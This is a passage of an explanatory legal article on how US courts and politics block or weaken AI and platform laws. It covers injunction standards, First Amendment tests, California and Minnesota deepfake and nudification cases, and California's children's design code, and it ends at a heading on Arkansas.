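# Why AI laws are blocked, repealed or weakened, and how to write rules that last

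## How a law can be blocked, repealed or weakened

Laws on artificial intelligence and online platforms can lose their force in court or through politics. In court, a company or trade association sues, and a judge orders officials not to enforce the law. In politics, a governor vetoes a bill, a legislature postpones or rewrites its own statute, or a higher level of government overrides it. Court orders and political reversals are both common in the United States, where the states have written most of the law on AI, and both often come before a law takes effect.

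In the American lawsuits, the plaintiff tends to be a company that the law would regulate, or an association of such companies, and the defendant is usually the state's attorney general, who enforces the law. The most active plaintiff is NetChoice, an internet trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The case starts before a single federal judge in a district court. The losing side can appeal to one of the regional courts of appeals, known as circuits (California falls within the Ninth Circuit), and can then ask the Supreme Court to step in. Plaintiffs rely above all on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars governments from restricting the freedom of speech of people and companies. It also limits compelled speech, meaning speech that a law requires, so even a duty to print a label or publish a report can be challenged in court.

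### Injunctions, stays and promises not to enforce

A lawsuit can take years, and the law may take effect in the meantime. Plaintiffs therefore ask at the outset for a preliminary injunction, an order that bars officials from enforcing the law while the case goes on. The test comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The plaintiff must show all of the following:

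1. It is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, on the legal question at the heart of the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment could not undo.
3. The balance of harms between the two sides tips in its favor.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, arguing that sonar injures whales and dolphins. The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required that the harm be likely. It lifted the two restrictions that the Navy contested because it thought the Navy's need to train plainly outweighed the groups' interests. The Court did not decide whether the groups were right about the law, so a plaintiff with a good legal argument can still lose.

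In speech cases the first factor usually decides the outcome, because courts generally treat even a short loss of speech rights as irreparable harm. *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, concerned a law requiring social media platforms to show health information to minors. Colorado's attorney general conceded that if NetChoice was likely to win on the merits, the remaining factors also favored an injunction. Judge William Martínez therefore examined only the merits and blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, eight weeks before it was due to take effect.

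A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction of who will win, and the final judgment may go the other way. Virginia drivers who had lost their licenses over unpaid court fines won a preliminary injunction in 2018, and the legislature repealed the law before trial. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the drivers could not collect their legal fees as the winning side, because no court had conclusively decided their claims. It cited an earlier case in which protesters won a preliminary injunction against a rule on beach attire, held their protest, and then lost once the judge had considered the case in full. Likewise, a judge who refuses a preliminary injunction has not declared the law valid.

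A stay suspends a court's order during an appeal. A state that loses at the first stage can ask the court of appeals to stay the injunction, and if the court agrees, the state can enforce its law while the appeal continues. The test resembles the one for injunctions. As Oyez (2008), an archive of Supreme Court cases, summarizes *Nken v. Holder*, the applicant must show more than a possibility of success and of irreparable injury, and the court then considers harm to the other party and the public interest. In June 2025 a district judge blocked a Mississippi law on minors' access to social media. An appeals court stayed the injunction, as MLex's *US Supreme Court declines to reinstate block on Mississippi age-gating law* (2025) recounts, and on August 14 the Supreme Court declined to lift the stay, so Mississippi could keep enforcing the law. The Court gave no reasons. In a separate opinion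 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the law "likely unconstitutional" but voted to leave the stay in place because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it.

Enforcement can also stop without a court order if an attorney general promises not to enforce a law until the court rules, usually in an agreement that both sides file with the judge. The promise lasts only as long as its terms provide, and it is not evidence of whether the law is valid. Pauses in general don't predict the outcome of a lawsuit. For example, enforcement of a New York law on price labels stopped during a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge*, and the state then won in the trial court.

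### How much of the law, and for whom

A plaintiff has to choose how much of a law to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) describes two options. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is unconstitutional when officials apply it to the plaintiff's own conduct. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff attacks the statute itself, across its applications. A facial challenge can block more of a law's applications but is harder to win.

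*Moody v. NetChoice* showed how much harder a facial challenge is. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms remove, rank or label users' posts. NetChoice and another trade group challenged both laws on their face. One court of appeals blocked Florida's law and another let Texas's stand. On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court threw out both decisions because neither court had done the analysis that a facial challenge requires.

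Outside speech cases, a facial challenge normally succeeds only if the law has no valid applications or lacks a "plainly legitimate sweep". The First Amendment test is easier to meet, requiring that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A court must first determine everything the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest. The parties in *Moody* had argued as if the laws reached only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the justices also asked about Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments on Venmo and rides on Uber. They added that curating a feed is expression, and that Texas was unlikely to be able to enforce its law against the platforms' main feeds.

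When the Florida case returned to the trial court, the trade groups hedged by amending their complaint to make several claims at once. According to the federal judge's order in *NetChoice v. Moody* (2025), these included a facial claim and an as-applied claim limited to members' websites when those sites curate and distribute other people's speech.

*Moody* gives less protection to a law that imposes the same duty on everyone. Colorado argued that platforms could comply in countless ways, and its chief information officer had not yet published the standards for the notices. Judge Martínez still found a facial challenge proper. Every covered platform had to tell minors about the effects of social media on their health, so any flaw in that duty applied to all of them. Many AI laws impose uniform duties, such as a standard label or report, and are open to the same argument.

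As-applied claims are harder for a trade group to bring. A plaintiff needs standing, which is a sufficient stake in the dispute, and an association's standing comes from its members. On September 9, the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld a finding that NetChoice could not pursue its as-applied claim against the feed provisions of a California law on personalized feeds for minors without more information and the participation of individual members. Platforms' feeds work differently, so an association cannot easily speak for all of them.

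Until 2025, federal district judges sometimes barred the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, not just the people who had sued. The Supreme Court largely ended this practice in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (June 27, 2025), after three district judges had blocked, for everyone, a presidential order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Court held that such universal injunctions likely exceed the power that Congress gave federal courts in 1789. An order may go only as far as it must to give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue. The case concerned an executive order, but the reasoning was about the powers of federal courts, so it also bears on orders against state laws. People in the same position can still join together in a class action.

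*CASA* did not settle whether a trade group's lawsuit can protect members not named in the complaint. The government had argued that it cannot, and the justices said in a footnote that they were not addressing the point. Some courts had already limited their orders to members. In January 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the same California feeds law during an appeal, but only for NetChoice's member companies, as Courthouse News reported. A law reported as "blocked" may therefore be on hold for Meta but still enforceable against a small competitor outside the association.

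### Three tests for laws about speech

Once a judge rules that a law regulates speech, the judge picks a legal test, and that choice often decides the case. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests that matter for laws that compel speech. Two are named after Supreme Court cases from the 1980s, *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the law must satisfy |
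|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates or restricts speech because of its content | It serves a compelling state interest and is narrowly tailored to it; in practice, no less restrictive means would do |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction, such as advertising | The interest is substantial, the law directly advances it, and the law is no more extensive than necessary |
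| *Zauderer* review | Required disclosures in commercial speech | The information is purely factual and uncontroversial, the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and it is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

Suppose a company sues over a state law that requires every chatbot company to print the line "AI wrote these answers, and some may be wrong" at the top of each conversation.

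Under *Zauderer* the state should win. The line is true of every chatbot on the market, and nobody seriously disputes it. It plainly relates to the state's interest in keeping customers from being misled, and it takes up one line of the company's screen space.

Under *Central Hudson* the result depends on evidence. Protecting consumers is a substantial interest, but the state must show that the label works, perhaps with a study in which people who saw it checked more of the answers. The company will also ask why the label must appear in every conversation, including those of programmers who have used the product daily for a year. A judge might uphold the law or find that a notice at sign-up would have been enough.

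Under strict scrutiny, the state probably loses with the same label it defended under the other two tests. Even if the judge accepts that the state's interest is compelling, the state could pursue it without forcing the company to say anything, by running its own advertising campaign, teaching the subject in schools, or prosecuting companies that actually deceive people.

The wording of a label affects which test the judge picks. If the invented line read "Talking to chatbots can harm your mental health", the company would argue that the science is contested and that the state was forcing it to speak against its own product. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are already more wary of such disclosures than of ones that tell users how a product works, though no formal rule separates the two.

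Two rulings from the fall of 2025 are consistent with that suspicion. New York requires sellers that set individual prices from a customer's data to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." On October 8, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected a retail association's First Amendment challenge to the requirement. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) excerpts his opinion at length. Applying *Zauderer*, Rakoff reasoned that the disclosure is always accurate because it is required only when true, and that a seller's wish not to make it does not make it controversial. Sellers also remain free to tell customers that such pricing is good. The association's appeal was before the Second Circuit in February 2026, when the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the law.

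By contrast, a federal court paused Colorado's law requiring notices to minors. A platform could comply by showing a pop-up after an hour's use in a day, or late at night, and then at least every half hour. The notice had to help young users understand how social media affects the developing brain, with support from peer-reviewed research or a state resource bank. Judge Martínez agreed that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people, but regarded the required messages as opinions on social, political and scientific matters, as CPR News' *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025) reported, and so applied strict scrutiny. The judge found that the state had not used the least restrictive means. Platforms could choose their own wording, but this did not solve the constitutional problem, which was that they had to speak at all.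 The ruling is preliminary, whereas Rakoff's ended the New York case in the trial court.

Lawyers cannot yet confidently predict which test a court will apply. Some judges apply *Zauderer* to almost any factual disclosure about a product, while others would limit it to laws that prevent deception. Courts have also been narrowing what counts as commercial speech.

### Other grounds for striking down a law

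A law is vague when people cannot tell what it forbids or requires. Vague laws violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, partly because officials can decide after the fact who broke them. The law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that on March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit found that California's children's design code was likely vague in its limits on the use of data and its ban on "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

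Overbreadth is the First Amendment form of the facial challenge. A judge can strike down a whole law that has some valid uses if it also restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to those uses.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. The trade groups suing Florida, for instance, argue that its law conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post.

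The dormant Commerce Clause is a rule that judges have inferred from Congress's power over trade among the states. It bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Companies invoke it when one state's rules would in effect govern a product they sell nationwide.

When a court blocks or strikes down part of a law, severability determines how much of the rest survives. Courts ask whether the remaining provisions still make sense and can work alone, and legislatures often include a clause to encourage judges to save what they can. When the Ninth Circuit first reviewed the California design code in 2024, it upheld the injunction against a duty to write risk reports. As the trial judge recounted in *NetChoice v. AG California* (2025), it also upheld the injunction against provisions that were "not grammatically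 severable" from that duty, and lifted the rest.

### Political routes

Elected officials can undo a law without asking whether it is constitutional:

- A governor or president can veto a bill. Legislators can usually override the veto only with a supermajority, often two thirds of each chamber.
- A legislature can delay a law by moving its effective date. The text stays on the books, but nobody has to comply yet, and opponents gain time to seek deeper changes.
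- It can amend the law, for example by narrowing a definition so that fewer companies fall under it, or by dropping a duty.
- It can repeal the law outright. Repeal may also end a lawsuit before any court has ruled finally on the constitutional question, as it did for the Virginia drivers.
- A president or governor can revoke an executive order. Because such an order never passed through a legislature, a successor can cancel it with a signature.
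- A higher level of government can override a lower one. Congress can displace state law, and a state can generally do the same to its cities.

The federal government was pursuing the last of these routes against state AI laws in 2026. The law firm White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that the Trump administration considers onerous, and a legislative framework in which the administration urges Congress to replace burdensome state laws with a single light national standard. The administration needs the courts to strike down a state law or Congress to override it, since a president has no general power to cancel one.

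## Bans on AI-made images: election deepfakes and nudification

California and Minnesota have banned election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures of candidates and officials, such as an AI-made video of a politician saying something they never said. Minnesota has also banned "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude. Satirists and technology companies sued over all of these laws.

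### Two California laws and one parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign ad narrated by an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris. In the narration, the fake Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reshared it on his social network, X, without mentioning that. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on September 17 signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued minutes later, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024).

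Both laws applied to "materially deceptive" media, meaning digitally created or altered pictures, video or audio that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record.

- AB 2655, the platform law, covered websites and apps with at least a million users in California. As X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes it, they had to let users report election deepfakes, respond to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label whatever met the definition. They also had to find and remove copies. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's response could ask a judge to order compliance.
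- AB 2839, the distribution ban, covered almost anyone who spread such media about candidates, election officials or voting equipment, if it was likely to hurt a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result. Any recipient could sue for damages. Satire was legal only with a prescribed label.

The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert, the video platform Rumble, and X Corp., which runs X, filed their own suits. Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, heard the cases together.

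### How Section 230 defeated the platform law

A newspaper that prints a libelous letter from a reader can be liable for it, because the editors chose to publish it. Congress decided in 1996 that websites should not face the same liability for what their users post. Under Section 230, a claim fails if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the material, and the material came from somebody else. The statute also preempts state laws that impose conflicting liability. It does not protect the user who wrote the post, or a website's own statements.

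The platform law fitted this pattern closely. X and Rumble are online services, and the deepfakes came from users. Deciding what to remove is part of a publisher's role, and the companies faced court orders for failing to remove or label posts.

On appeal, California makes three arguments against this reasoning, according to X Corp.'s summary. First, the state says the law does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial discretion. X Corp. answers that Section 230 exists partly to stop governments from taking that discretion away. Second, the state says platforms need not actively monitor posts. X Corp. replies that monitoring is only one of several triggers for protection, and that the duty to find copies requires monitoring anyway. Third, the state describes the duty as a general one to follow the law. This is the weakest argument, because if it succeeded, a legislature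 could avoid Section 230 entirely by writing any demand for removal into a statute.

Mendez ruled against the state from the bench on August 5, 2025. On August 20, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), which permanently bars California from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble but leaves their First Amendment claims undecided. In the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the state agreed not to enforce the law against any online service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment.

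California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025, and in January 2026 asked it to reinstate the law. The appeal was pending when the plaintiffs filed their answers on March 11, 2026. Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rumble also argue on appeal that the law violates the First Amendment, so a win for the state on Section 230 might not be enough to revive it.

Under an August 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling in a separate case, *California v. Meta*, a company that loses a Section 230 argument at the start of a lawsuit can no longer appeal immediately (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, published by the digital rights group EFF). The court reasoned that the statute provides a defense to liability, not immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Platforms therefore have more to gain from challenging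 a state law before anyone enforces it, as X Corp. did.

### Why the distribution ban failed

Section 230 helped Kohls less because he made the videos himself, so his case against the distribution ban, AB 2839, rested on the First Amendment. The law took effect as soon as Newsom signed it, and on October 2, 2024, Mendez blocked it with a preliminary injunction, which the state did not appeal. Mendez made the trial court's final ruling on August 29, 2025, when he granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute.

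In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez found that the law singled out speech by its topic, viewpoint and speaker. The viewpoint problem was the most serious. The law banned deepfakes that made a candidate look bad but not equally false ones that made the candidate look good. Candidates and broadcasters could also post deceptive media if they added a disclaimer, but ordinary users had that option only for jokes. Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied.

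California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud law, which the First Amendment has long allowed. Mendez answered that those laws require real injury, while AB 2839 punished speech that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm. They also allow only the injured person to sue, while AB 2839 let nearly everyone who saw the video do so.

The state did win on the importance of its goal. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, and pointed to the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and told people not to vote. But the law still failed strict scrutiny, because the judge saw several less restrictive options:

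- banning false statements about when, where or how to vote
- banning only falsehoods that actually obstruct or intimidate voters
- letting only candidates who have suffered harm sue
- paying for public education, or relying on fact-checking

The state's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert replied that tools such as X's Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts, already work at scale. Mendez found that the state, which carried the burden of proof, had not seriously explored the alternatives. Better evidence might change that part of the analysis in another case, but it would not fix the viewpoint problem. In the judge's view, that problem made the law invalid in every application, so weighing valid and invalid uses, as *Moody* requires, could not save it.

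Mendez also rejected the required label for satire. At the required size, it would have filled the screen on many videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California asked him to strike only the font-size rule and keep the label. He declined because the remaining text would have required labels from comedians but not from people who intended to deceive.

Mendez also held the law unconstitutionally vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders may or may not hurt the candidate, depending on who watches it. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was illegal. The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs, although the reasoning would apply to anyone.

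### Minnesota's election law and the cost of waiting

Minnesota made spreading certain election deepfakes a crime in May 2023. The law applies to a person who spreads a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person depicted, and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person must know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake. Amendments in 2024 extended the ban to periods before party conventions and during absentee voting, and made offending candidates forfeit their nomination or office.

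Kohls challenged this law too, in September 2024, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reshared the Harris video without a label. On January 10, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) denied a preliminary injunction. The same day, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, the court struck out an expert declaration filed by the state because it contained fake citations generated by AI.

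The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reprints most of the court's reasoning. The court held that Kohls lacked standing because the statute covers only deepfakes realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe them, and nobody could reasonably believe a video marked "PARODY". Mendez had read similar wording in California's law the other way in Kohls's successful challenge over the same video, because people had mistaken his videos for real ones.

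Franson did have standing, since she had shared the video without the label. She was denied a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months after the law's enactment to sue. Such injunctions are meant for urgent harm, and a long delay undercuts the claim of urgency. Franson argued that the delay should be counted from the 2024 amendments, but these had changed only the timing and penalties, not the basic ban, which she had voted for in 2023. She also pointed out that there were no federal elections that year. The judges replied that there were state and local ones, and that her complaint covered those too.

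The Eighth Circuit ruled only on whether the district judge had acted within reasonable discretion, not on whether the statute is constitutional. Kohls and Franson had agreed to pause the case in the trial court while they appealed, hoping for guidance on the merits, but the appeals judges said that providing it was not their job. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction, for which her delay matters less. On March 9, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a rehearing. Minnesota's attorney general was still citing the February decision as good law in August.

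X Corp. is also challenging the statute in the same federal district court, in *X Corp. v. Ellison*. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's rehearing petition (2026) cites a December 2, 2025, decision in that suit. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported in February that the state could keep enforcing the law.

The Eighth Circuit is not generally lenient toward limits on election speech. In an August 20 opinion by Judge David Stras (2026), it disagreed with a district judge who had refused an injunction against another Minnesota law. The plaintiffs wanted to say, based on their reading of the state constitution, that certain felons cannot vote. The decision complicates Mendez's suggestion that states could safely ban falsehoods about voting. Such a ban has a better chance of surviving a court challenge if it covers only facts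 like the date of an election.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's nudification law, HF 1606, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting people use nudification technology. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), to "nudify" is to alter or generate an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. The law exempts work that depends substantially on a human creator's own technical or artistic skill, such as careful editing in Photoshop.

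Three women testified for Minnesota's nudification bill in February 2026. A man they knew and trusted had used AI to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. Jessica Guistolise told legislators that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account, and that she did not know where the images had gone. The bill passed 197 to 1, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7. Companies can face penalties of up to $500,000 for a violation, and victims can sue for damages.

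Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on July 27, five days before the law was due to take effect. Its image tool, Grok Imagine, was an obvious target of the law. The state cited an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days after xAI launched a new editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

Judge Donovan Frank twice denied xAI emergency relief from Minnesota's nudification ban. On July 31, the *Order* (2026) denied a temporary restraining order, a short-term block that a judge can issue before a full hearing. Frank cited the trial court's decision in Kohls's case and noted that xAI had asked for relief nearly three months after Walz signed the bill and only three days before it took effect. On September 4, after a hearing, Frank also denied a preliminary injunction. Frank reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would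 have acted faster, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), and found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day.

The state's argument about xAI's delay had a good comparison in the challenge to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same date as the nudification law. Opponents of that ban sued in May and early June and received a ruling on July 27, the day xAI filed its complaint. The state also relied on *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a 2026 decision in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the district judge had presumed irreparable harm simply from the case involving speech. In the Eighth Circuit, then, even a plaintiff with a strong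 speech claim has to prove irreparable harm separately, and delay in suing is evidence against such harm.

Surprisingly, the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction on October 2, 2026, for the duration of the appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The judges may have thought that xAI's wait of under three months, which ended before the law took effect, was very different from Franson's 16 months. They may also have thought xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment.

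The order's scope is also uncertain. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI. After *CASA*, an order that protected every maker of nudification apps would be hard to justify. As of October 2026, no court had ruled on whether the ban is constitutional.

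### Is the ban overbroad?

xAI's main argument is overbreadth. The company says it could be liable for harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, as TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports. The argument is plausible because of a borrowed definition. HF 1606 takes "intimate part" from Minnesota's law on sexual assault, where the term includes the breast, buttocks, groin and inner thigh. xAI also objects that the law has no exception for art, news, medicine or politics, or for images that the subject wanted, and that it punishes companies that forbid nudification and try to prevent it. A business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, according to the company. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image.

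In its reply, Minnesota first denies that the law regulates speech. It argues that offering Grok Imagine to the public is conduct, much like selling lock picks, and that any speech belongs to the users. The state adds that xAI cannot sue on the users' behalf because xAI says it bans the very images they would be making. If a court accepts these arguments, it will not reach the overbreadth claim. But the law identifies a forbidden tool by what its pictures show, so a judge could easily call it a rule about content, which would lead to strict scrutiny.

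The state distinguishes a competitive swimmer who chose to appear in a Speedo from a fully dressed man whom software has put in one. The law covers only the altered photo, in which the man did not choose to show his body. This is a sensible account of the harm, but with it the state concedes that the ban covers some pictures without nudity. The state also argues that people remain free to make the same content by other means. A satirist can use Photoshop to turn a politician into a shirtless strongman, and a consenting adult can take a nude photo. Unrealistic parody falls outside the definition in any case.

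The outcome may depend on how the law's unconstitutional applications compare with its constitutional ones, which courts must weigh under *Moody*. xAI has offered examples of harmless images but no count of them, and the figures in its complaint help the state. In 2026 xAI had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, so a court that accepts these numbers as typical of what the law covers would have trouble striking down the whole statute.

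### Banning the tool or banning the sharing

xAI also argues that Minnesota could rely on laws against sharing, including the federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty that took effect in May 2026.

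| | Minnesota's HF 1606 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Companies that supply the tool | People who publish the images; platforms that fail to remove them |
| When liability begins | When the tool makes the image, even if only one user sees it | On publication, or 48 hours after a valid request |
| Images made with consent | Covered | Publishing them with consent is legal |
| Matters of public concern | No exception | Excluded from the crime, for images of adults |
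| Penalty | Up to $500,000 per violation, plus victims' lawsuits | Up to two years in prison for images of adults and three for children; federal regulators can penalize platforms |

The sharing ban's limits on consent and public concern make it easier to defend under the First Amendment. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld a state law against sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. The federal removal duty resembles the one in California's platform law, which set a 72-hour deadline, according to Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Section 230 stopped California from imposing that duty, but Congress can make exceptions to that federal statute.

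A sharing ban is weaker in practice. Someone must find the image before anyone can report it, and prosecutors must identify a person within their reach. More than half of victims do not know who made the images, according to testimony the state cites, and Guistolise could not have asked a platform to remove pictures she could not locate. Minnesota also argues that the injury happens when the software produces the image, whether or not anyone shares it. A ban on the tool, which the European Union has also adopted, applies at that stage, and it can change products quickly. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before Frank's September ruling.

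Minnesota argues in court that existing laws have plainly failed, citing the volume of abuse on Grok. That volume is good evidence that criminal penalties for sharing did not deter many users. It is weaker evidence about the federal removal duty, which had been in force for only about ten weeks when xAI sued.

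## Children's online safety laws in California, Arkansas and Texas

Minnesota's nudification law bans a single product feature. Most proposals for safer AI would give developers a less specific duty to look for risks and reduce them, or to avoid designs that harm users. Most American case law on such design duties comes from lawsuits over children's use of social media, and lawyers on both sides of AI cases will draw on it.

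A ban on chatbots that make teenagers emotionally dependent would closely resemble an Arkansas ban on practices that cause addiction. A duty on AI developers to assess and mitigate risks would closely resemble the first provision to fall in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. The Code could also cover a chatbot popular with high school students, because it applies to any online service that children are likely to use.

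### California's duty to assess risks

California's legislature passed the Design Code unanimously in 2022. It covers larger for-profit businesses whose online services are "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. Its central duty was to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment, a report on how a company's data practices put children at risk and how the company would reduce those risks. Where relevant, the report had to address product design, algorithms, media that plays automatically and harmful content. A company could owe up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, but had 90 days to fix a problem after a warning from the attorney general.

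NetChoice sued before the Code took effect, and in 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked all of it. In August 2024, shortly after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that injunction but kept the block on the risk-report requirement.

The risk report requirement failed even under the demanding test for facial challenges because every covered company had to write a report. California argued that the requirement concerned data management, but the statute defined the relevant data practices by a list of factors that included harmful content, so a company could not finish the report without giving an opinion on which content hurts children. As NetChoice summarized the ruling, the requirement compelled speech and turned companies into "roving censors". A duty to assess hazards that do not depend on content, such as whether a children's app leaks location data, would avoid much of this objection.

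### The second injunction and the 2026 ruling

Back in the trial court, NetChoice challenged the definition of a covered business. A company may have to consider whether it offers games, cartoons, music or celebrities that appeal to children to find out whether the Code applies. NetChoice argued that this makes coverage depend on content, which would subject the whole statute to strict scrutiny. Judge Freeman agreed and blocked the Code again on March 13, 2025. As a fallback, she also blocked seven provisions individually.

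The Ninth Circuit reversed most of this on March 12, 2026, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Judge Milan Smith explained that the definition lists six indicators, any one of which is enough. Some involve content, but others depend only on whether many of the service's users are children. California's examples of services that might qualify this way included Lyft, Ticketmaster, Venmo and Peloton. NetChoice had concentrated on companies that publish content and had not shown how the Code would apply to the others. The judges acknowledged that surveying every covered service may be unrealistic, but NetChoice had chosen a facial challenge and could have sued on behalf of particular members instead.

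The duty to estimate users' ages survived for a similar reason. A company need not estimate ages if it gives all users the privacy protections meant for children, and California had offered evidence of estimation methods that need no extra data. The judges sent the question back for a fuller record.

NetChoice did better on its vagueness claim, which does not require a survey of the whole industry. The Code prohibits using a child's personal information in ways that a business knows, or has reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. California gave easy examples, such as using the data to connect a child with an abuser, but the judges asked about harder ones, such as lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. Because the text refers to "a child", one unhappy user among millions might be enough to violate the Code.

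California also defended the phrase "best interests of children" by pointing to family law, where judges use a similar standard to decide custody. But a custody judge hears evidence about one child, while a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its product. The words "reason to know" did not help either, since a company cannot know it is causing a harm that the law does not define.

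| Part of the Design Code | Position after March 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports and mitigation | Blocked | Compelled opinions about harmful content |
| 90-day period to fix violations | Blocked | Tied by its wording to the risk reports |
| Four limits on the use of children's data | Blocked | Vague |
| Ban on manipulative "dark patterns" | Blocked | Vague about which harms count |
| Age estimation | Injunction lifted | Record too thin for a facial challenge |
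| The Code as a whole | Injunction lifted | Record too thin; severability unresolved |

The severability dispute concerned the 90-day period. Judge Freeman thought legislators would not have passed the Code without it, because the bill became law only after they added it. The appeals judges pointed out that the same amendments also changed other parts of the bill. Under California law, a court must ask whether the legislature would have preferred keeping the valid parts of the law to having no law, and the evidence on that was inconclusive.

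The case went back to Judge Freeman. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that the state had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case, so the Code might stay unenforced for some time even where no injunction applies.

### Arkansas and the ban on causing addiction

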